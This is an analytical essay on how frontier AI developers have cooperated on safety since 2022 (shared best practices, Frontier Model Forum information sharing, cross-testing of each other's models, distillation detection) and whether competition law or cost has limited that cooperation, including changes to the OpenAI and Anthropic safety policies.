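An exemption from competition law would change little unless that law is what stops developers from cooperating. They have worked together several times since 2022, but have nearly always given up little to do so. This fits the race argument, but it also fits the lawyers' warnings, because the kinds of cooperation that require developers to give up the most are mostly also the ones that carry the most legal risk.

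### Joint work since 2022

On 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, jointly published a short set of recommendations called *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022). They advised companies to ban harmful uses such as spam and to enforce the ban, for example by filtering content or approving customers in advance. They also recommended testing models, publishing known weaknesses and treating the people who review outputs with respect. The three companies called the list preliminary and invited others to take part. The recommendations were not binding, and nobody was responsible for checking whether companies followed them. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft contributed supportive statements, but none of these included a promise to adopt the practices.

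In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta have since joined. Part of its mandate was to set up secure ways to share information about AI risks. All its members eventually signed an agreement to do this, which it announced in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

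- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

The list does not include release dates or training plans. Only members can take part, and sharing is voluntary, so a member that studied the others' jailbreaks without sharing its own would not obviously be breaking the agreement. As a contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained, the agreement's full text is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but it did not report how much each member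 had contributed. The Forum also planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading developers.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI published its results on 27 August and linked to Anthropic's (OpenAI, 2025).

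Neither company's models were consistently better. The Claude models were slightly better than OpenAI's o3 at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while the OpenAI models refused less often and made more things up. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because each company knew its own models better and the tests were deliberately difficult.

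OpenAI and Anthropic each examined only models that the other had already released, and OpenAI accessed Anthropic's through a public interface. This approach avoided most of the legal risk that Hua and Belfield saw in mutual inspection, but it could not reveal a danger before the public had access to the model. The results also did not cover OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched about three weeks before publishing them.

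On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation of their models. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, so stopping it may make the public safer. Stopping distillation also protects the companies' lead over Chinese competitors.

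### What the cooperation cost

The table orders these activities by roughly how much each participant gave up.

| Joint activity | Date | Cost to each company |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting distillation | Reported April 2026 | Probably less than the commercial benefit |
| Best practices for language models | June 2022 | Almost nothing, since the advice was not binding |
| Sharing flaws and threats | From March 2025 | Staff and lawyers' time, and some technical knowledge |
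| Funding safety research through the Forum | From 2023 | A share of just over $10 million |
| Testing each other's models | Summer 2025 | Staff time and some unflattering publicity |
| Agreed delay or pause | None established | Months of sales, and possibly the lead |

The Forum's executive director told Congress in June that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If the six members had paid $10 million in equal shares over nearly three years, each would have spent about $560,000 a year, little more than the upper end of the pay Belfield reported for a single AI specialist.

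The payoff table used by Askell and colleagues helps explain why developers began with forms of cooperation that risked little. In the stag hunt example, a careful developer got 0 if its rival was careless, and it would cooperate only if it saw more than a 2/3 chance that the rival would too. Suppose instead that a careful developer with a careless rival loses only a little staff time and gets 1.9, while the other payoffs stay at 4, 3 and 2. It will then cooperate if it sees more than a 1 in 11 chance that the rival will do the same. A developer that reports a jailbreak and gets nothing in return is in roughly this position, but one that stops training for six months while its rival continues loses much more.

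The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but the record is short and includes only cooperation that became public. Nobody outside the companies can yet say where the September 2026 contacts among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind fall on this scale, because the cost depends on what they agreed to, if anything.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The race argument also predicts that developers will relax their precautions if their rivals are careless. Two leading developers have written this possibility into their safety policies.

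OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, summarised changes to the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Under one new provision, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably compared with the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision.

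Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 4. OpenAI could then lower its own to 5. If the rival had the same policy, it could not respond by going down to 3, because it too would have to remain more protective than its competitor, so the provision does not by itself create an endless race to the bottom. But it lets the least careful developer, which may have no such policy, determine how far the others can lower their safeguards. The third condition might stop them sooner, though OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met that condition. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

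Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. This applied whatever other developers did. Anthropic hoped its example would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Each company could adopt its policy independently, without the legal risk of an agreement with competitors.

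On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard unilaterally. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, says that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

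Anthropic did keep some commitments, but they depend on its competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay if necessary.
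- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first commitment resembles the caution that Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for a team with a publicly known lead, and the second resembles a stag hunt. None of the commitments requires a delay in the situation the race argument is about, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

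The new policy is stricter in some respects, requiring Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and outside experts to review them in certain circumstances. But an unconditional promise to pause has become conditional, and Anthropic gives its rivals' conduct as a reason. Anthropic acknowledges that no developer had yet been left behind in the way it describes. It changed its policy because it expected this to happen, much as a developer in the payoff table cuts corners when it expects its rival to.

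Anthropic (2026) said it withdrew its unconditional promise partly because of rivals, but also because its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and because the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic had managed the earlier, cheaper safeguards against chemical and biological weapons by itself and "at reasonable costs". It withdrew the promise before the more expensive ones were required.

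### Signs that lawyers slowed cooperation

Developers have often said that clearer law would help them cooperate. According to Just Security, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all suggested for years that antitrust concerns are an obstacle. These statements are weak evidence on their own that the law held them back. Asking for clarity commits a company to nothing, and a company that does not want to cooperate can use legal risk as an excuse. The companies that asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption in 2026 also had an interest in describing the law as a serious obstacle.

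Reports from inside the companies are somewhat better evidence. A Just Security article reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often name their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for the lack of cooperation. It also cites a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which expected "risk-averse in-house legal teams" to block significant contact between ordinary employees of different companies unless they had guidance or a safe harbour. Nobody can check the off-the-record remarks, and the 2024 analysis was a prediction.

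The Frontier Model Forum took about 20 months from its launch to announce an information-sharing agreement, although sharing information was part of its original mandate. It spent about a year of that time working with members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and on "necessary legal protections". Not all of this delay was due to competition law, since the companies also had to protect their intellectual property and decide what was safe to share. But the law evidently shaped the agreement, and the Forum later said that its system ensured antitrust compliance, among other things.

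Meserole's evidence on distillation is the most specific. According to Just Security, he said the companies had not discussed how to counter it and had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify it. This is compatible with Bloomberg's report, which was about detection. The companies seem to have agreed to tell each other what an attack looks like, but not to have discussed how they would respond.

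The Forum depends on its members for support, so Meserole is not a neutral witness. But the Forum has a policy against lobbying, and in his written testimony Meserole asked only for clear guidance on what companies may share under existing law. He named export control law as well as antitrust law, so an exemption from antitrust law might not remove all the lawyers' objections. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing information.

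### What enforcers did

Before September 2026, when subscribers sued four AI developers, no competition authority is publicly known to have brought a case against developers for cooperating on safety. The companies publicised both the 2022 recommendations and the 2025 tests, and neither led to a known investigation. A company lawyer could reasonably have concluded that published advice and tests of released models were legally safe.

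The lack of cases is much weaker evidence about whether the law held back riskier cooperation. If lawyers stopped companies from agreeing to delay their models, enforcers would have had nothing to investigate. An absence of cases is therefore likely whether the law was harmless or a very effective deterrent.

Officials also gave companies some reason to be careful. On 16 April 2026, ten days after Bloomberg's report, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to discuss the cooperation against distillation specifically but called it "certainly something that we monitor in the AI space", Semafor reported. He said his division talked every day about how to help American AI succeed without allowing unlawful information-sharing and collaboration. He was open to new approaches, but he did not say that sharing information about distillation was lawful.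 A cautious lawyer might have found this more worrying than silence, even though the government supported the companies' work against Chinese competitors.

The response to an agreed slowdown was less favorable. On 15 September, three days before the subscribers sued, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he distrusted requests for an exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Two weeks later, the FTC was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over harm to consumers, not cooperation between rivals, according to Ruberry (2026) in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*.

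Whether or not the subscribers win, their lawsuit shows that discussing a slowdown carried a real legal risk, though not that earlier fears about sharing safety information were justified. As Huamani describes the complaint, the alleged coordination began to take shape only with the employees' statement of July 2026, more than a year after the Forum's members had agreed to exchange information about flaws and threats.

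### Other reasons not to cooperate

Developers have commercial reasons to keep safety research secret. A technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful, and a frank account of a model's faults may embarrass its maker. The contributor to the online discussion about the Forum suggested that company lawyers and press officers might be more willing to let sensitive research be shared with other labs than published, because sharing carries less risk of bad publicity. If so, some of the caution that employees attribute to lawyers may have little to do with competition law.

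Distrust and a lack of will may matter too. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI does not belong to the Forum, nor do any start-ups or smaller companies. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", a remark quoted by Felstead. No law prevented OpenAI from giving safety a higher priority.

Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests to released models because they feared regulators. But neither company would have wanted its closest competitor to study its unreleased models, even if the law had clearly allowed it. Testing only released models protected the companies from legal risk and from giving away secrets, so we cannot tell from the tests which concern mattered more.

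Cases in which cost and legal risk point in different directions are more informative:

| | Low legal risk | High or uncertain legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap or profitable** | Companies published joint advice and shared information about flaws | Forum members did not discuss how to counter distillation |
| **Costly** | No developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause, and Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause | No agreed pause is known, though subscribers allege an agreed slowdown |

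Competition law, or uncertainty about it, probably prevented some useful cooperation that companies wanted, since cost cannot explain their silence about countering distillation. The law does not explain why no developer signed a Windfall Clause or why Anthropic did not keep its promise, because a company may lawfully do either by itself. Cost would probably have prevented most of the expensive cooperation even without the legal obstacle. These conclusions are tentative because each box contains only one or two examples.

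Competition law could still have contributed indirectly to Anthropic's decision. Anthropic did not name it among its reasons in February, but said that it could not bear the burden alone. If developers had been able to promise each other to keep strict safeguards, Anthropic might have had less reason to retreat. However, there is no public evidence that any competitor had offered to make such a promise.

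Anthropic still expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitors' safety measures are strong enough to trigger its second commitment. Competitors could provide much of that information by publishing detailed safety reports and letting outside experts review them, with little legal risk if each company decides to do so independently.
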